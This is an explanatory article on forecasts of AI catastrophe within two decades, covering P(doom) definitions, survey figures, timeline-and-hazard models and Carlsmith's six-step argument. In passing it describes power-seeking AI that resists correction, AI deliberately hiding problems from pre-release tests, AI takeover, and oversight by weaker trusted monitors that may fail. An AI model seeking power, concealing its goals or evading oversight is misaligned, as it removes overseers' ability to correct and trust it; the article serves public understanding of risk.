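# Imminent AI doomsday: predictions of catastrophe within two decades and the probabilities behind them

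## What is predicted, by when, and what counts as catastrophe

Predictions of an imminent AI doomsday hold that AI has a substantial chance of killing humanity, or permanently ending humanity's control over its own future, within about twenty years. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Two months later Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the full text.

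People feared a rogue superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human, acting against human wishes) long before these statements, but they used to expect the worst in perhaps ten years. By November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they were talking about the next few years, though a disaster within months remained an outlier view even among them.

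Hubinger's statement is hard to compare with Christiano's because Hubinger's concerns the death of every human by about 2036, while Christiano's concerns a loss of control by late 2029 that many people might survive. A reader could consistently accept either and reject the other. Most published figures on AI catastrophe also differ in the outcome and date they refer to, so these need to be defined before the figures are given.

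### What a bare P(doom) leaves out

"P(doom)" uses the notation of probability theory, in which P(x) is the probability of x. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write it, in a May 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong, and for more than a decade it remained shorthand among the forum's readers and some AI researchers. It came into general use in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines the term as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario.

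Someone who gives only a probability of AI catastrophe, such as "20%", leaves out the outcome, the deadline and the assumed conditions. As for the outcome, Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

A prediction's deadline can easily change when it is reported. Hubinger wrote of the next decade, which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article changed this to "this decade", which ends six years earlier, in 2030, perhaps because Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, had resigned that week, saying that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

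A person's probability of catastrophe with no deadline must be at least as high as their probability for any fixed period, because it covers the whole future. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, randomly assigns respondents different versions of its question about extinction, only some of which include the words "within a hundred years", according to its *FAQ* on the survey's method. In 2023 the average answer was 16.2% with no deadline and 14.4% with the hundred-year limit. The first figure is higher, as expected, but the gap is small, which could mean that respondents placed nearly all of the risk in the coming century, or that they paid little attention to the deadline.

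In his lecture, Christiano says he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and as easily as they could. This is a **conditional probability** because it applies only if developers act that way. An **unconditional probability** averages over all possible scenarios, weighted by their likelihood. Christiano gives no number for this, but he thinks the risk "remains exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses. The condition is easily lost when people repeat the estimate. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who introduces the transcript, first describes the risk as perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions, but by the end of the same sentence he speaks of driving it "down from 50%".

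A single word can change the condition in a survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard that used the AI Impacts question but added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded". The audience's average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. The paper gives the added word as one possible reason, along with the more obvious one that people who come to an evening event about AI risk are self-selected.

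### The outcomes that sources count

Most of the definitions in use come from four bodies of work. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest round of AI Impacts' survey. Christiano's lectures define takeover. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers given in May and June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Initiative, reports a Delphi study that asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

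| What counts | Who uses it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Every human dies | Hubinger, in the L.A. Times | Within a decade, to about 2036 |
| Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment | AI Impacts | None in one version, a hundred years in another |
| AI takeover: AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and nobody can stop them | Christiano, in Christiano and Wiblin | Three years, to late 2029 |
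| An AI-related catastrophe in which, over five years, more than a tenth of those living at the outset die | Forecasting Research Institute | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization | Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| One AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute | End of 2050 |

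The table lists events roughly from worst to mildest, but each event does not necessarily include the one above it. An engineered pandemic that killed 900 million people before the world recovered would pass the 10% threshold without being an extinction or a takeover. A bloodless takeover would be a catastrophe by Christiano's definition but would leave the Forecasting Research Institute's death count at zero. A low forecast for mass death is therefore compatible with a high probability of **disempowerment**, humanity's permanent and severe loss of control over its future, whether or not people die.

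*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), distinguishes catastrophic from existential risks by whether humanity could recover. Catastrophic risks affect about a tenth of the world's people and leave recovery possible. An **existential catastrophe** makes recovery impossible, either because everyone is dead or because something has permanently closed off humanity's prospects, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. The distinction matters a great deal for what is at stake, but it is hard to use in forecasts because nobody alive today could confirm that a loss of control was permanent. Forecasters can count deaths and settle a question on a fixed date, which gives panels a good practical reason to use a death toll even when it misses much of what people fear.

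The death tolls that count as catastrophe vary widely. The Institute's threshold is ten percent of the population, which today is more than 800 million people. The Delphi study's threshold is a million deaths, or roughly one person in eight thousand. Grey and Segerie list the 1918 influenza among historical catastrophes, with 50 to 100 million deaths, but that was about 3% to 6% of the people then alive, so it would have fallen short of the Institute's threshold.

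Financial thresholds make the scale harder to interpret. The Delphi study counts a loss above $100 billion as "catastrophic", its top grade. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same sum for its lesser harm event, whose death threshold is 20,000 times lower than the study's. A very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could meet both definitions. Such an attack need not be far outside experience, since the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that an authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some experts focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture.

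News reports often give the percentages without the thresholds. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within about a decade is not unreasonable. It then presents the Delphi study's estimate, also 10%, as less alarming. Hinton's figure refers to a death toll about eight thousand times larger, and the study's experts actually gave a probability of at least 10% to each of 18 of the 24 risks.

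### One person, several probabilities

Even a single forecaster needs several numbers. In April 2023, after people had misread some figures he gave on a podcast, Christiano published a post called "My views on 'doom'" that separated them:

- 22% for an AI takeover, made up of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later one by AI that those systems build in turn;
- 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of building powerful AI, which he defined as AI able to make human labor obsolete;
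- 46% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years.

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some futures twice. The post gives enough detail to split them into pieces that do not overlap:

| Piece | Probability | In the 22%? | In the 20%? | In the 46%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover, and most humans survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
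| Most humans die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Some other irreversible damage, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | No | No | Yes |

Christiano's estimates, then, put half of the takeover probability and nearly half of the mass-death probability on scenarios where only one of the two happens. Asked for his P(doom) that spring, he could consistently have said 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the definition. Six days after the post, a newspaper reported in a headline that he gave a 50% chance that AI "ends in 'doom'".

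Christiano cautioned that his numbers were best guesses with "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. The table subtracts some of these numbers from others to show how the categories fit together, but the results are not measurements.

In the discussion under the post, Christiano also put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid one, compared with 15% when he allowed for such efforts. The coin-flip odds in the 2026 lecture are thus close to a number he already held in 2023, under a slightly different condition. He has since added a calendar date, whereas the ten years in the 2023 post start whenever powerful AI arrives, with no year given.

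### Reading a dated probability

**Powerful AI** means AI at or above expert human level across most work. Sources define this milestone differently and use various names for it, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and, in the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence, which means machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The wording can change the predicted date by decades. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The two milestones sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart.

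Surveys report group results as medians or means. The **median** is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the **mean** is the ordinary average. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 23.6%. If the last person's answer rises to 99%, the mean rises to 25.4% but the median stays at 5%. Estimates of AI catastrophe usually have this lopsided shape, with many small answers and a minority of very large ones. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the AI Impacts question on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Both figures are accurate, so a writer can quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to reassure them. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent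 thinks, but it doesn't show how worried the minority is.

Getting an overall probability from conditional ones requires weighting each by how likely its scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the 10% threshold under two assumptions, and for 2030 the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A forecaster who accepts both figures and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and the only possibilities would have an overall probability of 0.54%, the average of the two. If the same forecaster became convinced that progress will be rapid, that probability would nearly double to 1%, even if they still thought rapid progress was exactly as dangerous as before.

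A **cumulative probability** is the chance that something has happened by a given date. In September 2026 Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). That month he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The 15% includes the 4%, which leaves 11 percentage points for the second and third years together. A cumulative probability cannot fall as the deadline moves later, so a forecaster who gives 10% by 2030 and 8% by 2040 for the same event has made a mistake.

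All of these estimates are statements of belief, since there are no past AI takeovers from which to compute a frequency. Christiano told the Toronto audience that any number for the event expresses "someone's subjective opinion", and Hinton has called such estimates gut feeling. They can still differ in how coherent they are and how well they reflect the evidence.

A **near-term prediction** is a claim that AI catastrophe has a substantial probability within about twenty years, which from late 2026 means by roughly the mid-2040s. Christiano's three years and Hubinger's decade both fall well inside that span. A probability for the whole century does not qualify unless its author also says how much of it falls before the mid-2040s. Nor does a probability measured from the arrival of powerful AI, unless it comes with an estimate of when that will be. Someone who agrees with every probability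 in Christiano's 2023 post but expects powerful AI in 2060 has not made a near-term prediction.

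## Theory: how an arrival date and a conditional risk give a probability for each year

To give a probability of catastrophe for a particular year, a forecaster has to combine three estimates. The **arrival distribution** is the probability that powerful AI exists by each year. The **conditional risk** is the probability of catastrophe given that powerful AI has arrived, and it may depend on the arrival year. The **delay** is the time between arrival and catastrophe, if a catastrophe happens.

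The probability of catastrophe by year t is then

P(t) = Σ p(a) × r(a) × D(t − a), summed over every arrival year a up to t.

Here p(a) is the chance that powerful AI arrives in year a, r(a) is the conditional risk for that arrival year, and D(t − a) is the chance that the delay lasts no more than t − a years. The formula multiplies these three chances for each possible arrival year and adds up the results. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival in 2028, a 20% risk of catastrophe if that happens, and a 50% chance that the catastrophe would follow within two years. Arrival in 2028 then contributes 10% × 20% × 50%, or one percentage point, to the probability for 2030.

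The formula leaves out disasters that need only weaker AI, such as a pandemic engineered with the help of today's models. Anyone who counts those has to add their probability separately.

### Two forecasters

Forecaster A gives powerful AI a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2030, 80% by 2040 and 95% by 2100. Forecaster B gives 5%, 30% and 90% for the same dates. The table shows the resulting probabilities of catastrophe under different assumptions about risk and delay.

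| Assumption | Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, no delay | A | 10% | 16% | 19% |
| | B | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| 30% risk if AI arrives by 2030, 10% if later, no delay | A | 15% | 18% | 19.5% |
| | B | 1.5% | 4% | 10% |
| 30% or 10% risk as above, three-year delay | A | 3.8% | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| | B | 0.4% | 3.3% | 9.7% |

With a flat 20% risk, A and B give similar values of P(doom) for this century, 19% and 18%, but their probabilities for 2030 differ tenfold. Someone who heard only the figures for the century would think A and B had the same view.

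Assuming a higher risk for early arrival changes the last column most. A's first 50 percentage points of arrival probability carry a 30% risk, which contributes 15 points to its total, and all later arrivals add only 4.5. Most of B's arrival probability falls late, when the risk is 10%, so its figure for the century drops to about half of A's.

The last two rows show the results if catastrophe always comes three years after arrival and arrivals are equally likely in each year within a period. A then gives a 12.5% chance of arrival to each year from 2027 to 2030, but only an arrival in 2027 leaves enough time for a catastrophe by 2030. A's probability of catastrophe by 2030 drops from 15% to 3.8%, while the figures for 2040 and 2100 hardly change. A delay of four years or more would reduce both forecasters' probabilities for 2030 to zero. Someone can therefore expect powerful AI very soon,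 think it extremely dangerous, and give a tiny probability of catastrophe by 2030 without contradiction.

A forecaster who defines catastrophe as AI takeover should use a shorter delay after the arrival date than one who defines it as a large death toll, since AI systems might take control years before many people die.

### Why the curve levels off

In every row the probability rises and then levels off far below 100%. Even after any delay has ended, P(t) can't exceed the chance that powerful AI ever arrives multiplied by the average conditional risk. For A, with a flat 20% risk, that ceiling is 19% if the remaining 5% is the chance that powerful AI never arrives, and 20% if it is the chance that it arrives after 2100.

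McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, explains the curve's shape using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which accumulate for as long as humanity stays exposed, and step risks, which come with a single transition. McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk because afterwards either the catastrophe has happened or an AI that shares human goals can prevent further ones. This is a strong assumption. If each new generation of AI brings new dangers, the conditional risk has to include them, and the curve may keep rising for decades.

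The **hazard rate** is the probability per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a flat 20% risk and no delay, A's hazard rate averages about 2.6% a year from 2027 to 2030 and only 0.06% a year after 2040, because by then powerful AI has probably arrived and done no lasting harm. If the early rate continued, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be 86%, but A's actual figure is 19%. Christiano's September estimates for one and three years imply a hazard rate that rises from 4% in the first year to nearly 6% a year in the following two, but they don't cover later years.

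*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses monthly hazards, which add up to a cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%, slightly less than 12% because the event can happen only once.

Gan, an economist, applies this to a scenario from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of takeover if developers go at full speed. Gan chose a hazard that grows steeply with capability, from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, and one that stayed at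 1.20 for a month would give about a 70% chance of catastrophe in that month. These numbers follow from the project's illustrative judgments and Gan's choice of curve, and neither the project nor Gan presents them as measurements. But they illustrate that most of the danger can fall within a few months, which an annual figure doesn't show.

### Scott Alexander's chain of estimates

The blogger Scott Alexander published estimates of arrival dates, delays and risks in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, in June 2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates how long after AGI several later milestones will come. His median is four years for AI that is obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years for AI actually doing half of knowledge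 work, because companies and regulators are slow.

His delay runs from AGI to a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years, a 50% chance of less than ten, and a 75% chance of less than fifty, and calls the estimate a hand-wavey combination of his other gaps. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate the human population, and this is his P(doom). If they do not, he gives a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential, such as a lasting tyranny. Since 30% of the remaining 80% is 24%, his answers imply a 44% chance of existential catastrophe on the broader definition.

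Alexander does not turn the chain into a probability for each year, but spreading his probabilities evenly between the dates he gives allows a rough calculation. If the gap does not depend on the arrival date, the chance of passing the point of no return is about 8% by the end of 2030 and about a third by the end of 2044. Multiplying these by a 20% risk gives a bit under 2% and about 7%.

The gap probably does depend on the arrival date, though, because Alexander gives AI that speeds up AI research as a reason both for an early AGI and for a short gap afterwards. In the extreme case where the two always move together, the futures with AGI by 2027 are also those with a gap under three years. The chance of passing the point of no return is then 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2044, which makes the risk 5% and 10%. His answers are consistent with any figure between this case and the one where the gap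 doesn't depend on the arrival date, so a third to a half of his 20% falls before 2045.

His dates may already have changed. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, though he leans towards the later ones within the group. In November 2026 the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Whether early arrival is more dangerous

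The two-forecaster example assumed that early arrival is three times as dangerous as late arrival. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to think early arrival is more dangerous. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Compared with 2027, the later dates give safety researchers eight or eighteen more years to learn and train successors, and governments the same extra time to notice the problem and start spending on it.

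Forethought also expects a later arrival to come with a slower takeoff, meaning slower progress after AI automates its own research. If each improvement is hard to make, AI both arrives later and then advances more slowly. Better software can also speed up AI research faster than new chip factories can, and AI will probably automate the software work first. Slow progress matters because many plans for preventing AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and these plans work less well when each model is far more capable than the last.

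In this argument, much of the link between date and danger exists because hard technical problems both delay arrival and slow takeoff. A government-imposed delay would provide extra time but wouldn't make those problems harder, so takeoff could still be fast when the delay ended. The AI Futures Project addresses speed directly. In its illustrative numbers, a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk cuts the chance of takeover from 75% to around 40%.

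In Gan's model, slowing AI development without safety research raises the total risk. Part of the hazard comes from operating an AI system of a given capability, and that part grows with every extra month. Another part comes from each advance in capability and is the same at any speed. Delay helps only because safety knowledge accumulates, with each month of research removing 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose this rate so that a year's pause at the start would reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40%, so the model isn't independent evidence that a pause works that well. As Gan notes, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

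Published guesses at the size of the effect are gentler than the threefold drop in the example. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each further year of research would remove about one percentage point. That implies 42% for arrival in 2030 and 32% for 2040. The forecaster Eli Lifland, writing as elifland on LessWrong in about 2022, gave a full set of probabilities:

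| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Conditional risk | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 5.45% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 20.85% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 33.35% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 50.45% |

Lifland gave the first two columns of numbers and the overall total. The running total does not account for any delay. On these numbers, a forecaster could have a P(doom) of 50% and a probability of about 5% for arrivals before 2030. Lifland thought more time would help technical work but was unsure whether it would help governments and companies coordinate, since the leaders of a later race might care less about safety.

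There are also reasons to think that a late arrival could be at least as dangerous. The most convincing, in Forethought's view, is that current AI may be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing, so they acquire a detailed understanding of human values before developers train them to act on it. A later system might instead learn from scratch, for example by learning to win strategy games, and lack that understanding. McAleese adds that computers will keep getting cheaper. If the hardware for superintelligence is cheap by the time anyone knows how to build it, many more groups can try, including some with no safety staff.

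A commenter under Lifland's post objected that someone who expects AGI soon has to ask what would have delayed it until 2042. Perhaps an accident in 2025 led to a ban that lasted until North Korea built AGI with much cheaper hardware. That future could be more dangerous than the 2042 imagined by someone with long timelines. So two people can give different conditional risks for the same year because they imagine different events leading up to it.

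Forethought still concludes that the risk is probably lower on longer timelines. The case for this is fairly good, since it would be surprising if years of additional research and warning made no difference, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Lifland's estimate of the conditional risk falls by less than a third over the whole range of dates, while arrival dates alone create a tenfold gap between A and B for 2030.

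### Why average estimates should not be multiplied

Multiplying an arrival probability by one average risk can give the wrong answer when the risk depends on the arrival date. In the example where early arrival is more dangerous, B's average conditional risk is 11% (a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, divided by a 90% chance of arrival). Multiplying that by B's 5% chance of arrival by 2030 gives about 0.6%, but the correct answer is 1.5%, because the average mostly reflects B's late, safer arrivals. With Lifland's gentler slope, the same method gives 4.5% for 2030 instead of 5.45%, a much smaller relative error.

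The problem gets worse when the averages come from a group. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2040 and a 50% conditional risk, while another gives 10% and 2%. Their own probabilities of catastrophe are 45% and 0.2%, with an average of 22.6%. But the average arrival probability is 50% and the average risk is 26%, and multiplying those gives only 13%. The difference is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

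average of (arrival × risk) = average arrival × average risk + covariance.

The shortcut gives too low a number when the people who expect AI soonest also think it most dangerous, because the covariance is then positive, and would give too high a number if they thought it safest. Medians are worse because they have no such simple correction. A survey that publishes only group medians for arrival and risk doesn't give readers enough information to combine them.

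Alexander avoids a similar mistake when he considers a pause. He gives a 40% chance that the US and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the danger and were equally likely in every future, his 20% risk estimate would fall to 12%. He leaves it at about 20%, partly because pauses are more likely in futures that were already safer, where progress is slow and early accidents have frightened people. Suppose half of all futures carry a 5% risk and half carry 35%, and pauses happen in 70% of the safer futures and 10% of the dangerous ones. Pauses then occur 40% of the time, but even if each one removed all risk, the total would only fall from 20% to 16.5%.

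His other reason is that a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and postponement lowers the probability of doom by a given date but doesn't change a P(doom) with no date. Alexander thinks a good pause could delay the danger by 20 to 50 years, which would move much of his risk past the mid-2040s even if the eventual total stayed the same.

### Planning by the 10% date

People who discuss arrival dates usually quote the median, the year by which powerful AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Greg Colbourn (2026), in *AI risk timelines*, argues that the headline date, and the deadline for a global treaty, should be the year by which the chance reaches 10%. In January 2026 he put that year at 2026, based on combined forecasts from prediction sites. He compares this to astronomers finding a 10% chance that aliens will land this year, a case in which few people would wait for the odds to reach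 50% before preparing.

A's median is 2030 and B's is 2060, but A reaches 10% during 2027 and B at the end of 2032. People with very different medians can therefore have nearly the same deadline if they plan by the 10% date, as the proposal suggests.

That early date is also easy to get wrong, because it depends on unlikely cases and on the exact definition of AGI. In the discussion under *AI Risk timelines*, one critic noted that under a forecasting question behind the estimate, a system counts as "weak AGI" if it passes a version of the Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a language puzzle, and learns an old video game. A system could do all that without being dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system has to pass every test, which implies wider ability, and added to his post the missing step in which AGI automates AI research and leads to superintelligence. The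 critic answered that developers could train one model for just those tasks. Another commenter put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 below one in 10,000, and for someone with that view the 10% date is too far off to serve as a deadline.

A treaty also has drawbacks that the 10% rule leaves out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the risk of launching superintelligence falls as safety work advances, but also counts the people who die of disease and age during the delay, about 170,000 a day. In his simplest model, which compares launching now with never launching, launching raises the life expectancy of people alive today unless the chance of annihilation exceeds about 97%. That result depends on assuming that superintelligence would extend life to around 1,400 years and giving no weight to future generations. When he allows for safety progress, the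 best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

Colbourn's deadline is for the arrival of AGI. It corresponds to a 10% chance of catastrophe only if, as he believes, superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If the conditional risk is 20%, the chance of catastrophe by that date is at most 2%, and lower if catastrophe would follow AGI only after a delay. In his 2022 version of the argument, *AGI x-risk timelines*, he noted that survey estimates of overall risk already reflect when respondents expect AGI to arrive, which is often late. He called for a survey asking in what year the chance of AGI reaches 10%, and how likely doom is if AGI arrives that year. Keeping each respondent's two answers together would preserve the link between early arrival and risk, which is lost when the answers are averaged separately.

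## Theory: arguments for how likely catastrophe is once powerful AI exists

The calculations above assumed a conditional risk of 20% for one forecaster and 50% for another. With no past cases to go by, people have to argue for a figure. Some list the steps that would lead to catastrophe and multiply their probabilities. Others list the things that could save humanity and estimate the chance that all of them fail. A smaller group argues that catastrophe is close to certain.

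### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans that take into account what they would gain from power over people. This is a lower bar than powerful AI, since excelling at a few such tasks is enough.

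The underlying worry is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner whose goals differ from its developers' has a reason to gain power and resist correction. Unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive, such a system would work against the people trying to fix the problem.

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
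| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
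| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases the 65% for the first step on his own forecast of AI progress, which his report does not argue for. He gives the second step only 80% because collections of narrow systems might do the same work without any of them planning strategically.

Carlsmith finds the third step hard to judge. Developers train AI by selecting for behavior they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the goals behind it, so unwanted goals are likely. But a system only has to behave safely in the situations it meets, and achieving that may be much easier than giving it exactly the right goals. Tests before release should also reveal many problems, unless the AI deliberately hides them.

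A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings before damage reaches that scale. But the least careful developers may release risky systems anyway and pressure the rest to follow. People might still regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster, since the US cut back on nuclear power after accidents and countries have avoided human cloning. The last step is slightly less than certain because AI systems that took control might create a good future.

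Dividing the 5.1% total by the 65% for the first step gives a risk of about 8% if that step happens. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain would get about 10% from the other four. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. When he tried low and high figures for each step, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%.

Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the six steps disagreed far more widely. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002%, mainly because he gave the third step 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, gave those steps 75% and 95% and put the overall risk at 65%.

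### The dispute over multiplying many steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage about a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that splitting an outcome into many stages and multiplying their probabilities tends to produce a small number whatever the outcome is.

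Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that every earlier step has happened, but people find it hard to imagine that those steps have happened. In a passage quoted in jefftk's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already passed the earlier ones.

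The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose that in half of all possible futures, developers and governments are careful, and Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps each have a 10% chance. In the other half they are careless, and each step has a 90% chance. Averaged over all futures, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of both. The correct answer is 41%, because a future in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage is probably one of the careless ones.

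Small errors also compound. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by ten percentage points more than doubles the total, to 12%.

Carlsmith acknowledges these problems. He adds that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He would raise his total by a percentage point or two for such cases. He also regrouped the argument into three steps and again got about 5%, though this was a weak test because he was so used to thinking in six. His main reply is that one overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. In the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), a commenter with forecasting experience said that good forecasters often split questions this way because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

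A survey by Alex Bates for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) gives some idea of the size of the effect. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a similar set of six steps, and separately about the overall chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, assuming someone builds AGI. Their average answers to the steps multiply to 18.7%, while their average direct answer was 23.2%. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, compared with his overall estimate of 65%.

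In these cases, the chain of steps gives a result a fifth to a third lower than the direct estimate. Some of that gap may come from routes to catastrophe outside the six steps, and some respondents may have adjusted their answers to make the two figures match. The gap is tiny compared with the one between Thorstad and Kokotajlo, which comes almost entirely from their beliefs about the individual steps.

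### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
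- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

Any one of these is enough, but each faces difficulties. A technical plateau would have to hold despite rapid progress and heavy investment, and it would have to prevent danger from millions of human-level AIs as well as from a superintelligence. A ban needs worldwide agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing. The philosophers think the most plausible route to a ban may be an AI accident, and they conclude that safety work that prevents small accidents could make a ban less likely.

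An AI could be aligned in this sense and still be indifferent to humanity, but an indifferent AI might compete with people for energy and materials or resist their attempts to control it. If it left Earth instead, companies would go back to building AIs they could use. Oversight depends on fallible parts, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and each new generation of AI can create dangers that older safety methods miss.

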